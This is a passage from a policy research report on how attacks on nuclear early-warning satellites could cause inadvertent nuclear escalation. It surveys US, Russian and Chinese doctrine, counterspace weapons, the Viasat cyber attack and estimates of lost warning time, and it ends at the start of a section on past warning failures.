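A public threat can also change how strongly an attack on the satellites suggests that a nuclear strike is coming. In the hypothetical wars described earlier, blinding the satellites was stronger evidence of a coming nuclear strike when conventional attackers did it less often. A threat of nuclear retaliation could have this effect if it deterred most conventional attackers but not the enemies already planning a nuclear strike. Attacks would then be rarer, but officials would have better reason to fear those that still happened.

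### The United States

American presidents use Nuclear Posture Reviews to set out their declaratory policy, which is what they say publicly about when they might use nuclear weapons. The 2010 and 2018 reviews both limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances". In 2018 the first Trump administration added two sentences to explain the phrase. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, described the addition as unprecedented.

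The added text in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) begins: "Extreme circumstances could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples include attacks on the population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies and its partners, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities."

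This wording covers early-warning satellites, although it does not mention satellites. It makes no exception for satellites with conventional uses or for attackers with conventional aims. If Russia disabled an American warning satellite only to help its regional missiles get through, the wording would cover that attack just as it would cover one that began a nuclear war.

But the Pentagon committed itself to very little. The phrase "could include" leaves the president free to do nothing. The review does not define "significant", so a reader cannot tell whether jamming one satellite for an hour would qualify. The list is also open-ended, so an enemy cannot assume that an attack is permitted because it is not listed.

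The Biden administration removed the list in its 2022 review. The review kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and referred more generally to deterring a narrow range of high-consequence, strategic-level attacks. It stated a goal of moving towards a "sole purpose" declaration, under which nuclear weapons would exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack, but did not adopt one. According to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026), both reviews left open using nuclear weapons first in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks.

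The two reviews therefore differ mainly in how plainly they warn an attacker. Under the 2022 wording, an enemy would have to infer that blinding the United States to nuclear attack might fall within the narrow range. The vaguer wording would help a president who did not want to escalate, because he would not have to ignore a specific threat his own government had published.

The US position in 2026 is less clear than officials suggest. The second Trump administration does not plan a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that declaratory policy from the first Trump term was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told reporters in August that declaratory policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026).

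Neither statement makes clear which wording applies. The 2022 review is still the most recent formal one, and the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) identifies it as the basis for the Pentagon's 2024 guidance on nuclear employment. But Colby has endorsed the 2018 version, which explicitly names warning systems. Under either wording, the United States could respond to an attack on warning satellites with nuclear weapons, and a cautious planner in Moscow or Beijing would assume that the 2018 list still applies.

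A separate review of nuclear strategy was still under way in September 2026, and it could affect how a president would respond to a satellite attack. Colby wants more limited nuclear options, which Liang takes to mean more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons. NBC News reported that the review would put less weight on damage limitation. If it does, American leaders would feel less of the pressure that Acton calls the damage-limitation window. But having more small nuclear weapons would also give a president more ways to respond to a satellite attack with a nuclear strike.

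Correll argued that more such weapons would make an adversary less likely to consider nuclear use in a regional war. Liang notes that Correll and Colby gave little indication of whether the weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or to respond to one. According to Breaking Defense, Colby fears a conventional regional war with local nuclear use more than a mass attack on the United States. Officials with that fear would be inclined to see the loss of warning satellites during a regional war as the prelude to a limited strike.

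### Russia

President Putin approved the current edition of Russia's nuclear deterrence principles on 19 November 2024, replacing the 2020 edition. He had announced the changes in September. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that he signed the new edition as Ukraine was striking the Bryansk region with longer-range American missiles, which suggests he meant the timing as a message to Ukraine's suppliers.

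The principles list conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The table below summarises the list in the 2020 edition and in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

| Condition | 2020 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile launch | Reliable data that missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | The same |
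| Weapons of mass destruction | Use against Russia or its allies | Adds use against Russian forces or facilities abroad |
| Critical state or military sites | Enemy action against sites whose loss would disrupt a response by nuclear forces | Nearly the same |
| Conventional aggression | A threat to the existence of the Russian state | A critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
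| Attack through the air or space | Not listed | Reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have launched in large numbers and crossed the border |

The condition about critical sites is the most relevant to satellites. An attack would qualify if it disrupted the response of Russia's nuclear forces, though the condition does not name early-warning satellites or any other space system. The wording is broad enough to cover jamming or a cyber operation as well as a missile strike.

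Whether the loss of Russia's warning satellites would meet this test depends on how Russia had planned to respond. Its submarines and dispersed mobile missiles could still retaliate after an American strike landed, so a cautious official could argue that the test had not been met. An official who expected to fire silo-based missiles before they were destroyed could argue that it had. Losing the satellites that carry orders to the nuclear forces would meet the test more easily, provided Russia had no adequate backup.

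An attack on Russia's warning sensors could affect two of its conditions for nuclear use in opposite ways. With fewer sensors, Russian leaders would find it harder to obtain "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on the way, and so harder to justify a launch on that ground. But they might decide that the attack itself met the condition about critical sites, and could then consider nuclear use without evidence that anyone had fired a missile at them.

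In all these cases, Russia permits itself to use nuclear weapons but does not promise to do so. British Pugwash's *Russia's Updated Declaration concerning its Nuclear-Weapon-Use Doctrine* quotes the passage on weapons of mass destruction and conventional aggression, in which Russia "reserves the right" to respond with nuclear weapons. The president decides whether to use them. Publishing the list still works as a threat, because any government planning to attack one of these sites has to consider that Russia might respond with nuclear weapons.

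Elsewhere, Russia's principles list the deployment of missile defences and strike weapons in orbit among the military dangers that nuclear deterrence should neutralise. Countering this danger is one purpose of Russia's nuclear forces, but such a deployment is not one of the conditions for using them.

The most conspicuous change to Russia's nuclear doctrine in 2024 lowered the stated threshold for nuclear use against a conventional attack. Since 2010, Russia had reserved such use for threats to "the very existence of a state" (Kacprzyk 2024, *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*). The new condition is a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. An attack on satellites would probably come during a conventional war, so the lower threshold could matter indirectly. But Russia left the condition about critical sites almost unchanged, so the revision gives little reason to think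 that Moscow had become more worried about losing its satellites.

### China: retaliation after a strike

China pledged in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and repeated the pledge in a November 2025 policy paper. It has published no list of non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. As written, the pledge therefore rules out a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on Chinese warning satellites.

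China built its forces to match the pledge. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) describes command systems designed for retaliation with land-based missiles after an enemy strike. The highest priority was strict control by the top leaders, followed by the survival of the command system.

A state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating loses much less when an enemy blinds its warning sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 300 missiles in silos and 60 on submarines or mobile launchers, and that a surprise attack would destroy nine-tenths of the silo missiles and none of the others. If the country plans to absorb the attack and then retaliate, it will have 90 missiles left whether or not its satellites work. If it plans to launch on warning, it could fire all 360 with working sensors but only 90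 if it had no warning at all, so blinding could reduce its retaliation by up to 270 missiles.

The state that waits also has better evidence when it decides. Its leaders respond to nuclear explosions on their territory, and sunlight on clouds or a computer fault is unlikely to be mistaken for those. The state's ability to retaliate does not depend on warning, but warning still gives leaders time to take shelter and mobile missiles time to move. A warning network can also serve missile defences, as the Carnegie Endowment (2015) pointed out when analysts were still guessing at China's plans.

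### China: early-warning counterstrike

China has been developing early-warning counterstrike, which the Pentagon treats as equivalent to launch on warning. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, by the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, allows a rapid counterstrike once China has established with certainty that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles.

The most detailed assessment is by Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, completed in July 2025. They found that China had all three things needed for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: sensors that could detect and track a nuclear strike, forces that could launch at short notice, and a command system that could process the warning and deliver an order in time. But they concluded that China did not yet appear to have adopted one.

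Defence24, drawing mainly on their study, cites some of the evidence for readiness. China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, keeps part of its arsenal on continuous alert. In one reported case, apparently an exercise, a brigade received warning of an incoming strike, fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the enemy warheads were due. China's missile force ordered more research on early-warning counterstrike as early as 2010, when its arsenal was small and more vulnerable to a disarming strike.

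In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) goes a little further than Logan and Saunders and judges that China is probably adopting the posture. She cites a 2024 US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that China was bringing its newer silos into that posture, though she is unsure how many silos China would keep on high alert. She also reports an analyst's suggestion that China may have used a 2024 missile test over the Pacific to rehearse such a launch.

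In its 2025 paper, China acknowledged only that it was improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". The Arms Control Association observes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim, repeated that December, that China was making progress towards early-warning counterstrike. The public evidence shows that China has acquired the means to launch on warning and practised the procedure, but not that its forces stand ready to do so every day.

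### Whether no-first-use would hold

Chinese sources disagree over whether early-warning counterstrike is compatible with the no-first-use pledge. The 2013 text assumes that it is, because the enemy would already have launched its missiles. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said in 2019 that launching on warning violated the pledge, and he called on all nuclear powers to abandon the practice.

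This disagreement matters if China loses its satellites. On Fu's interpretation, China would wait for a nuclear explosion, so a false radar report would do no irreversible harm. On the interpretation in the 2013 text, China's leaders would use their sensors to judge whether the enemy had already struck. If a radar gave a false alarm after an attack had disabled the satellites that might have corrected it, the pledge would not stop them from ordering a nuclear first strike, because they would sincerely believe they were retaliating.

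Cheng concludes that China still adheres to no-first-use in its doctrine and operations, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning the policy if the regime's survival were threatened. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a Chinese military text of 2004, listed conventional attacks on nuclear infrastructure among the situations that might justify lowering the threshold for nuclear deterrence. It recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons in those cases, but did not recommend using them. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist whom Cheng cites, suggests that even this may have been a bluff to discourage conventional attacks. The text predates China's early-warning satellites, so its list is weak evidence of how China's leaders would treat an attack on one.

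Much would then depend on how carefully China checked its remaining information. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found that Chinese specialists are well aware of false alarms. One writer in the military's newspaper cited American and Soviet false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. But most proposals that Richter and Tom found were technical, such as better filtering of infrared signals, and few involved political or procedural checks that might slow a response.

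Richter and Tom are particularly concerned about research on combining data from several sensors into a single assessment, sometimes using artificial intelligence. This can reduce the effect of errors in any one sensor and keep the system working if one fails, but it can also hide which sensors support the assessment. If an enemy disabled China's satellites, officers might keep receiving high-confidence assessments without realising that they were now based only on radar. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably does not require independent confirmation from two kinds of sensor, but acknowledge that secrecy prevents them from being highly confident.

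China's leaders might also struggle to stop a response once it had started. Defence24 reports that a launch order is thought to require approval from both the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, which could hardly meet in less than half an hour. A state that needs that long to approve a launch may prepare its response in advance. Defence24 therefore gives most weight to Xi Jinping's ability to forbid a launch if he learned that the apparent attack was an accident or a limited strike. He would be less likely to learn this without satellites.

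### How Russian and Chinese specialists judged the danger

Published doctrine contains little about whether officials expect a conventional war to become nuclear by mistake. In *Entanglement*, Acton, Arbatov and colleagues (2017) asked a Russian team and a Chinese team to assess the danger and compare their views with those of other specialists in their countries. The teams spoke to anonymous officials, military officers and analysts, so readers cannot check how representative these sources were.

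The Russian authors, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, warned that even a local conventional war could escalate quickly and unintentionally into a global nuclear one. Nuclear forces would probably be on high alert during the fighting. They wrote that Russian military thinkers regard NATO's dependence on space as a weakness that Russia would be bound to exploit, even in a conventional war.

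They thought some satellites were at greater risk than others. Communication satellites, including some that serve missile submarines and bombers, would be possible targets. Attacks on early-warning satellites could be more dangerous but were less likely. They expected both sides to leave these satellites alone in a non-nuclear war, with one main reservation: a country planning selective long-range strikes, conventional or nuclear, might first need to disable early-warning satellites to get past missile defences. They were therefore less pessimistic than Acton about how often such attacks would happen, though not about their consequences.

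They disagreed with most Russian strategists about how nuclear wars begin. Most strategists, they wrote, follow the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as a deliberate instrument of policy, and conclude that no great power would choose to start a nuclear war because none could gain from it. They replied that wars between great powers can grow out of a chain of military moves in which each side thinks it is defending itself. They pointed to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when neither superpower wanted war and, in their view, luck prevented it.

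Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, judged the risks to be real and growing, but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believed because of China's policy choices. This is less reassuring now, because China has moved towards launching on warning since 2017. Zhao and Li found that their Chinese colleagues were even less worried than they were. China had little experience of nuclear crises, and secrecy between parts of its system had slowed discussion of inadvertent escalation. Many Chinese experts believed that the danger came from how states used weapons and had little to do with the technology itself. Some suspected that Americans raised the subject to discredit China's military modernisation.

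Zhao and Li also reported that some Chinese experts had argued for considering attacks on American early-warning satellites in a conventional war, to help Chinese missiles reach regional targets. Zhao and Li feared that Washington could misread such attacks in the same way Acton describes for Russian ones. Their evidence that China might have a motive comes from this debate among Chinese experts.

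Some advocates of anti-satellite attacks saw the resulting confusion as an advantage for China. Zhao and Li pointed out that a confused United States might mistake a Chinese exercise or the movement of missile forces for preparation to use nuclear weapons, and attack those forces first. They also thought Washington probably overestimated how likely China was to use anti-satellite weapons. That belief might lead Washington to overreact to ambiguous signs and strike Chinese anti-satellite sites before China had decided to act.

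Zhao and Li found a similar difference in views over THAAD, an American missile defence system in South Korea. The United States says the system is there to stop North Korean missiles, but Chinese experts have concluded that its real target is China and have argued that China should be ready to attack it in a war. They expected Beijing to see such an attack as justified and understandable, and Washington to see it as extremely provocative.

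## What can be attacked and how much warning would be lost

Some Chinese experts have proposed attacking American warning satellites. China would need weapons that can reach geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where most of those satellites fly. So far, missiles have destroyed satellites only in low orbit, which extends to about 2,000 kilometres.

Counterspace weapons include any means of destroying, disabling or interfering with a satellite, its ground stations or its links. In its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, the Secure World Foundation, a private body that works on the safe use of space, covers 13 countries that are developing them. It found that armies now at war are using only the non-destructive kinds. The foundation considers the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals the most significant, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace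 chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

### Missiles fired from Earth

China destroyed one of its own defunct weather satellites with a missile in 2007. The United States shot down one of its own satellites in 2008, and Russia did the same in November 2021. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the debris from the Russian test at 1,500 trackable pieces, which endangered the crews of both the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from tests by the United States, Russia, China and India, 2,773 of which are still in orbit.

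There is much less evidence of a missile that could reach the warning satellites. In 2013 China launched an object that climbed to 30,000 kilometres, about 6,000 kilometres short of geosynchronous orbit. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judges that China probably intends to field weapons that reach that orbit, but no country has publicly hit a target there. *How the U.S., Russia and China Aim to Fight*, an article published at Georgetown University, goes further than this evidence when it concludes that no satellite is out of range today.

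A missile would also need roughly four hours, by a simple estimate, to coast up to geosynchronous orbit, but only minutes to reach a satellite in low orbit. American warning satellites would probably detect the launch, so officials in Washington would know who had fired long before the weapon arrived and would have several hours to decide what the attack meant.

### Satellites that approach other satellites

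A satellite that can manoeuvre close to another can inspect, spy on, repair or damage it. China and Russia have both demonstrated such approaches at the altitude where the warning satellites orbit. In 2022 China's SJ-21 satellite towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of geosynchronous orbit to a higher "graveyard" orbit. A spacecraft that can do this could presumably also drag a working satellite out of position. China's TJS-3 came within 10 kilometres of other countries' spacecraft several times in 2023, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026), a second-hand summary of a DIA assessment.

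TJS is short for "communication technology test" in Chinese, and China launched its Huoyan warning satellites under that label. In a war, US forces might want to disable a TJS satellite that had moved close to an American one. If they misjudged which kind of TJS satellite it was, they could blind part of China's warning system while trying to protect the American satellite.

Russia has a longer record in low orbit. The U.S. Space Force lists probable prototypes of orbital weapons that Russia deployed there in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four in orbits matching those of U.S. national security satellites. In June 2025, Russia also put a satellite into an unusual high orbit that takes it past many U.S. and allied satellites in the geosynchronous belt.

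A country can usually track a satellite approaching one of its own and identify the owner, but it cannot easily tell the satellite's purpose. In a crisis, a Russian satellite parked near an American warning satellite might be collecting intelligence or waiting for an order to attack. Washington would have to decide whether to tolerate the Russian satellite before it had done any harm.

### Lasers and jamming

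Lasers can dazzle a sensor temporarily or damage it permanently. Infrared sensors are among the sensors they can affect, according to the 2026 edition of the DIA's *Challenges to Security in Space*, as summarised in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit, and the DIA thinks more powerful ones may threaten higher orbits by the late 2020s.

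Distance protects the warning satellites for now. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the same beam delivers about 5,000 times less light per square metre to a satellite at 36,000 kilometres than to one at 500 kilometres. Since 2018, Russia has deployed its Peresvet laser with five strategic missile divisions to hide the movements of mobile missiles from satellites. Its likely targets are imaging satellites in low orbit. Because the laser protects nuclear forces, the United States could interpret its use during a conventional war as a sign that Russia was dispersing missiles to fire them.

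Jamming, the most common form of attack, drowns out a radio signal and normally does no lasting damage. Russia jams satellite navigation and communications across Europe, and Britain's Space Command reports that Russian ground stations persistently target British satellites. Most GPS jamming affects receivers in one area rather than the satellites, so it does not disable the nuclear-explosion detectors the satellites carry.

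A jammer can keep an infrared sensor's data from reaching the ground or keep orders from reaching the forces, but it cannot blind the sensor itself. US intelligence suggests that China may be developing jammers against the extremely high frequencies that the US military uses for its protected satellite links, including those of the AEHF satellites that carry nuclear orders.

The table compares these weapons with cyber operations, strikes on ground stations and nuclear explosions in space. Its entries on identifying the attacker are judgements based on how each weapon works.

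| Means of attack | Orbits within reach | How lasting the effect is | Identifying the attacker | What countries have shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from Earth | Low; China may be working on high orbits | Permanent, with debris | Easy, because the launch is visible | Four countries have destroyed their own satellites in low orbit |
| Approaching satellite | Low and geosynchronous | Temporary or permanent | Owner usually clear, purpose unclear | Close approaches, and the towing of a dead satellite |
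| Ground-based laser | Low; perhaps higher by the late 2020s | Temporary or permanent | Harder, especially if the sensor simply fails | Russia has deployed one with its missile forces |
| Jamming | Any, through the radio links | Usually ends with the jamming | Often possible by locating the transmitter | Routine use in current wars |
| Cyber operation | Any, mainly through ground systems | Hours to months | Slow and open to dispute | Wartime attack on Viasat in 2022 |
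| Strike on a ground station | Any that depends on the station | Until repair, or until a backup takes over | Usually easy | Within the power of ordinary conventional weapons |
| Nuclear explosion in space | Mainly orbits near the explosion | Permanent for many satellites | Probably easy | American and Soviet tests up to 1962 |

Raju and Wan list the kind of attack and the ease of attributing it among the factors that determine whether a clash in space escalates. These two factors can work against each other. A missile strike on a warning satellite is drastic but leaves little doubt about who did it. An attacker who wants to avoid escalation may instead choose a reversible cyber operation or a laser, which may leave the victim unsure whether an attack has happened.

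Ground stations are the easiest targets to reach because their locations are known and within range of ordinary weapons. An enemy could disable several satellites at once by hitting the main American control station in Colorado or one of Russia's two receiving centres on Russian territory. But that would mean bombing the homeland of a nuclear power, which is the kind of strike most likely to look like the start of a larger attack.

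### The cyber attack on Viasat

The best-documented wartime cyber attack on a satellite service hit KA-SAT, which belongs to the American company Viasat and provides internet access to Europe, on 24 February 2022. According to the European Union, the attack began about an hour before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The attackers disabled the modems in customers' homes and offices but did not damage the satellite. According to Viasat's account of March 2022, several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. In Germany, the maker of about 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor them remotely, though they kept generating power. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many customers waited weeks for a working modem. By the end of March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

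The effect on Ukraine's defence is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber security official, initially described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said the military had used the satellite service mainly as a backup to landlines.

The European Union, Britain, the United States and several allies publicly blamed Russia on 10 May 2022, 75 days after the attack. Their intelligence services may well have reached the same conclusion much earlier, and the timing made Russia the obvious suspect from the first morning. But a government that wanted proof before responding to the loss of a warning satellite could not expect to get it during a missile's half-hour flight, and perhaps not even in the first week of a war.

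The attack is very weak evidence of how hardened military systems would hold up. It affected one consumer section of the network, and Viasat said that government customers using the same satellite lost no service. Tens of thousands of household modems give an attacker far more points of entry than a warning satellite that sends its data to a few guarded stations. The Secure World Foundation also reports breaches at the European Space Agency and unencrypted transmissions from communication satellites in geosynchronous orbit, but these too are evidence about civilian systems. It is not publicly known whether anyone could do the same to SBIRS or the Russian Tundra satellites.

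### American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend its forces against hostile action. No US official had publicly confirmed such weapons before. According to *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026), Meink called the disclosure necessary for deterrence but refused to say what type of weapons they were, how many there were, when the United States had launched them, or whether it had tested them.

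Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested that Meink might mean jammers, which would produce no debris. She told Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, that Russia and China already have jammers in orbit and that she assumed the United States did too. Jammers would violate neither the U.S. promise not to carry out destructive tests that leave debris nor the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

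Meink spoke only of defence, but a Space Force spokesperson said that commanders could also use the weapons to attack, according to *Mỹ lần đầu thừa nhận triển khai vũ khí trên quỹ đạo* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. The article also cites an unnamed Air Force official, who said the weapons might be able to neutralise satellites that helped an enemy attack US forces. This description best fits the reconnaissance satellites China uses to track American aircraft carriers. It could also fit a warning satellite whose data helped Russia or China defend against American missiles.

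Russia and China now have to plan without knowing which of their satellites the American weapons can reach. A cautious planner in Beijing would assume the weapons can reach all of China's satellites, including the few that watch for a nuclear attack. Both governments publicly condemned the disclosure. Military Times reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for space to be free of weapons. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop preparing for war in space, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’*, 2026).

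Samson fears the announcement will backfire, because China and Russia can cite it to justify their own weapons and because the United States depends on space more than either country does.

The United States is also developing space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system. Smith reports Meink's claim that the programme produced flight-ready hardware within a year of the first contract. In 2008, the United States destroyed a satellite with an interceptor built for missile defence, so Russian and Chinese planners will probably count the new interceptors as anti-satellite weapons too.

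### A Russian nuclear weapon in orbit

US officials have warned since 2024 that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. The Biden administration said that year that a suspected test satellite for the programme had been in orbit for two years. Russia denies the programme. It says the satellite, Cosmos 2553, tests electronic equipment under radiation, according to Global Times' *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (2026). In these statements, US officials describe the weapon as still in development and do not claim that Russia has put a nuclear warhead in orbit.

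American officials have described its reach in different ways. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that such a weapon would threaten everyone's satellites in low orbit. The US Space Force wrote in July that the weapon could threaten all satellites. According to David, the DIA warns in its 2026 assessment that Russia could tailor an explosion to affect satellites in most orbits, including navigation satellites in medium orbit and communication satellites in geosynchronous orbit.

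These statements are compatible if Russia could choose where to detonate the weapon, but one explosion would not affect every orbit equally. The Secure World Foundation, quoted in Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026), describes two stages of damage. Satellites in direct view of the explosion suffer immediately. Others fail over days, weeks or months as they pass through radiation trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. In 1962 Starfish Prime, an American test about 400 kilometres up, damaged several satellites in this way.

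A blast in low orbit would be about 35,000 kilometres from the warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Its direct radiation would be roughly 1,200 times weaker there than at 1,000 kilometres from the blast, so most or all of the satellites would probably survive. A blast in geosynchronous orbit could destroy nearby satellites. But if six satellites were spaced evenly around that orbit, neighbouring ones would be about 42,000 kilometres apart, so one weapon would be unlikely to destroy them all at once. These rough estimates leave out shielding and later radiation damage.

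Satellites in highly elliptical orbits face more risk from a low-altitude explosion, because they cross the radiation belts on every circuit. Russia's Tundra warning satellites fly such orbits, so Moscow could damage its own nuclear warning by using the weapon, which gives it a reason to hold back. But *Countering Russian escalation in space*, an Atlantic Council study (Klein and Starling Daniels, 2026), argues that Russian leaders would accept more damage to themselves than American analysts tend to assume.

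The weapon could also undermine the Space Force's plan to rely on satellites in low and medium orbits for missile warning over the pole. The low-orbit satellites would be among the most exposed to a nuclear explosion there. Acton (2024), in *Space Nukes Are Bad*, noted that the United States was not planning to harden its large low-orbit military constellation against radiation, although a contractor was studying hardening for missile-warning satellites in medium orbit.

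Acton is most worried about what would happen before the explosion. He imagines a war in which Russia has put three of these weapons in orbit, mainly to frighten Washington. The US president could destroy them with conventional missiles and is tempted to do so before President Putin detonates them. Putin knows this, which gives him a reason to detonate them first. The US president attacks, and Russia then fires ordinary nuclear missiles into space, where they destroy satellites as well as the orbiting weapons would have. Acton considers this kind of crisis instability more likely than the kind involving nuclear forces on Earth, because neither leader's first step would kill anyone directly.

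Detonating a nuclear weapon in orbit would itself be a use of nuclear weapons, and in most cases a deliberate one. It could still lead to inadvertent escalation if the United States misread the loss of satellites that served its nuclear forces.

### How many minutes the radars would leave

If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's rotation, a missile takes about 32 minutes to fly 10,000 kilometres along the path that requires the least energy. Satellites that report the launch within 2 minutes give about 30 minutes of warning. Without satellites, the warning time depends on where the radars are.

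A radar halfway along the path would detect the missile rising above its horizon after about 6 minutes, at a height of nearly 800 kilometres, leaving 26 minutes before impact. A radar 1,500 kilometres in front of the target would detect it after 15 minutes, leaving 17. A radar beside the target would detect it after 21 minutes, leaving 11. These estimates are close to the 10 to 25 minutes that the United States once expected from its northern radars. Real warning would be somewhat shorter, because radars search slightly above the horizon and crews need time to check each detection.

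If a radar covers the approach, satellites add little warning of a submarine-launched missile on an ordinary path. A 3,000-kilometre flight takes about 15 minutes, of which a coastal radar would give about 12 minutes of warning and satellites about 13. But a missile that never climbed above 100 kilometres would stay hidden from the radar until it was about 1,100 kilometres away, less than four minutes from impact. If no radar covers the approach, satellites provide the only warning.

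### What the United States would lose

The United States could lose one warning satellite without losing any warning time. If its six SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit were spaced evenly, every point on the equator would be in view of at least two. With one satellite gone, about a tenth of the equator would be in view of only one. Strategic Command's rules would lower the rating of a region in that strip, but crews would still detect a launch from there, and radar could still confirm it. The real satellites are not evenly spaced, so the effect would depend on which one was lost.

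If the United States lost every warning satellite, including the sensors in highly elliptical orbits, its warning of an attack from the north would fall from about 30 minutes to between 11 and 26. US silo missiles need about five minutes to launch after an order, so the president and advisers would have 6 to 21 minutes to assess the attack and decide. With the satellites, they would have about 25 minutes, but radar would not confirm the attack until partway through that time.

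The radars give much less warning of an attack from the south. In 1967 the Soviet Union deployed a system that could send a warhead partway round the Earth over Antarctica to avoid America's north-facing radars, according to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a study of Russian thinking about attacks on satellites. The study also reports that President Putin has revived the approach, with a test in May 2026. China may have tested a similar system in 2021, though Beijing said it was testing a reusable spacecraft. Raju and Wan noted that existing US warning systems would cover such missiles. Without the satellites, they might not, and the first firm evidence of an attack could be a nuclear explosion.

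### What Russia and China would lose

Russia has less to spare, because the four satellites that may be working are barely enough for a continuous watch. Losing one would open a six-hour gap every day if each covers a separate six hours, or a shorter gap if their coverage overlaps. Both governments could calculate when the gap would come, so Russian commanders would know when an American strike would be hardest to detect.

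During the gap, or at any hour if all four satellites were gone, Russia would depend on its radars. The radar near Murmansk is about 1,400 kilometres north of Moscow, so Moscow would have about 17 minutes' warning of a missile from the American silos. Because its radar network is large, Russia would probably still detect such an attack, but 13 minutes later and without infrared evidence.

China could lose all satellite warning of launches from American silos if just one satellite failed. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit can view a point at the latitude of Montana only if it is within about 77 degrees of longitude of that point. China's satellites over the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea are much too far west to view the silos. Only the one over the Pacific could view them, and only if it is near the International Date Line or further east.

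If China has three satellites and lost that one, its satellites could not detect the launch of the roughly 400 American land-based missiles. The other two could still detect submarine launches in the areas they cover. If China has five satellites, one of the others may provide a backup. China's radars are all on its own territory, so they would give between 11 and 17 minutes' warning, depending on the target. Their reported range of about 4,000 kilometres would reduce the 17 minutes to 16.

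All the figures in the table are estimates for the same 32-minute flight.

| Satellites working | Coverage from space | Warning before impact | Confirmation by both satellite and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: all | Worldwide, with most areas in view of at least two satellites | 30 minutes | Yes |
| United States: all but one | Worldwide, with more areas in view of only one | 30 minutes | Yes |
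| United States: none | None | 11–26 minutes from the north, perhaps none from the south | No |
| Russia: four | Continuous, with little to spare | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Russia: three | A gap of up to six hours a day | 30 minutes, or 17 during the gap | Not during the gap |
| Russia: none | None | 17 minutes for Moscow | No |
| China: three | American silos in view of one satellite at most | 30 minutes | Yes |
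| China: two, without the Pacific satellite | No view of the American silos | 11–17 minutes | No |
| China: none | None | 11–17 minutes | No |

Even if all three countries lost every satellite, their radars would still give them some warning of a missile attack from the north. But officials would have 4 to 19 fewer minutes to dismiss a false radar track, and no infrared data to check it against.

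The United States or Russia would probably not replace a destroyed satellite before the war ended, since each has launched its current types only about once every two years. A jammed link could recover within the hour. Commanders who had just lost contact with a satellite might not know at first whether it had been destroyed or its link had been jammed.

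## Past cases in which warning systems failed or were attacked

There is no public evidence that any nuclear power has destroyed another's warning satellites. The closest cases are attacks on warning radars by countries without nuclear weapons, and breakdowns that officials mistook, or could have mistaken, for an attack. The theory predicts that leaders who suddenly lose their warning systems will suspect a nuclear strike. These cases give some idea of what officials actually suspected, how far they escalated in response, and what changed their minds.

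### The dead lines of November 1961

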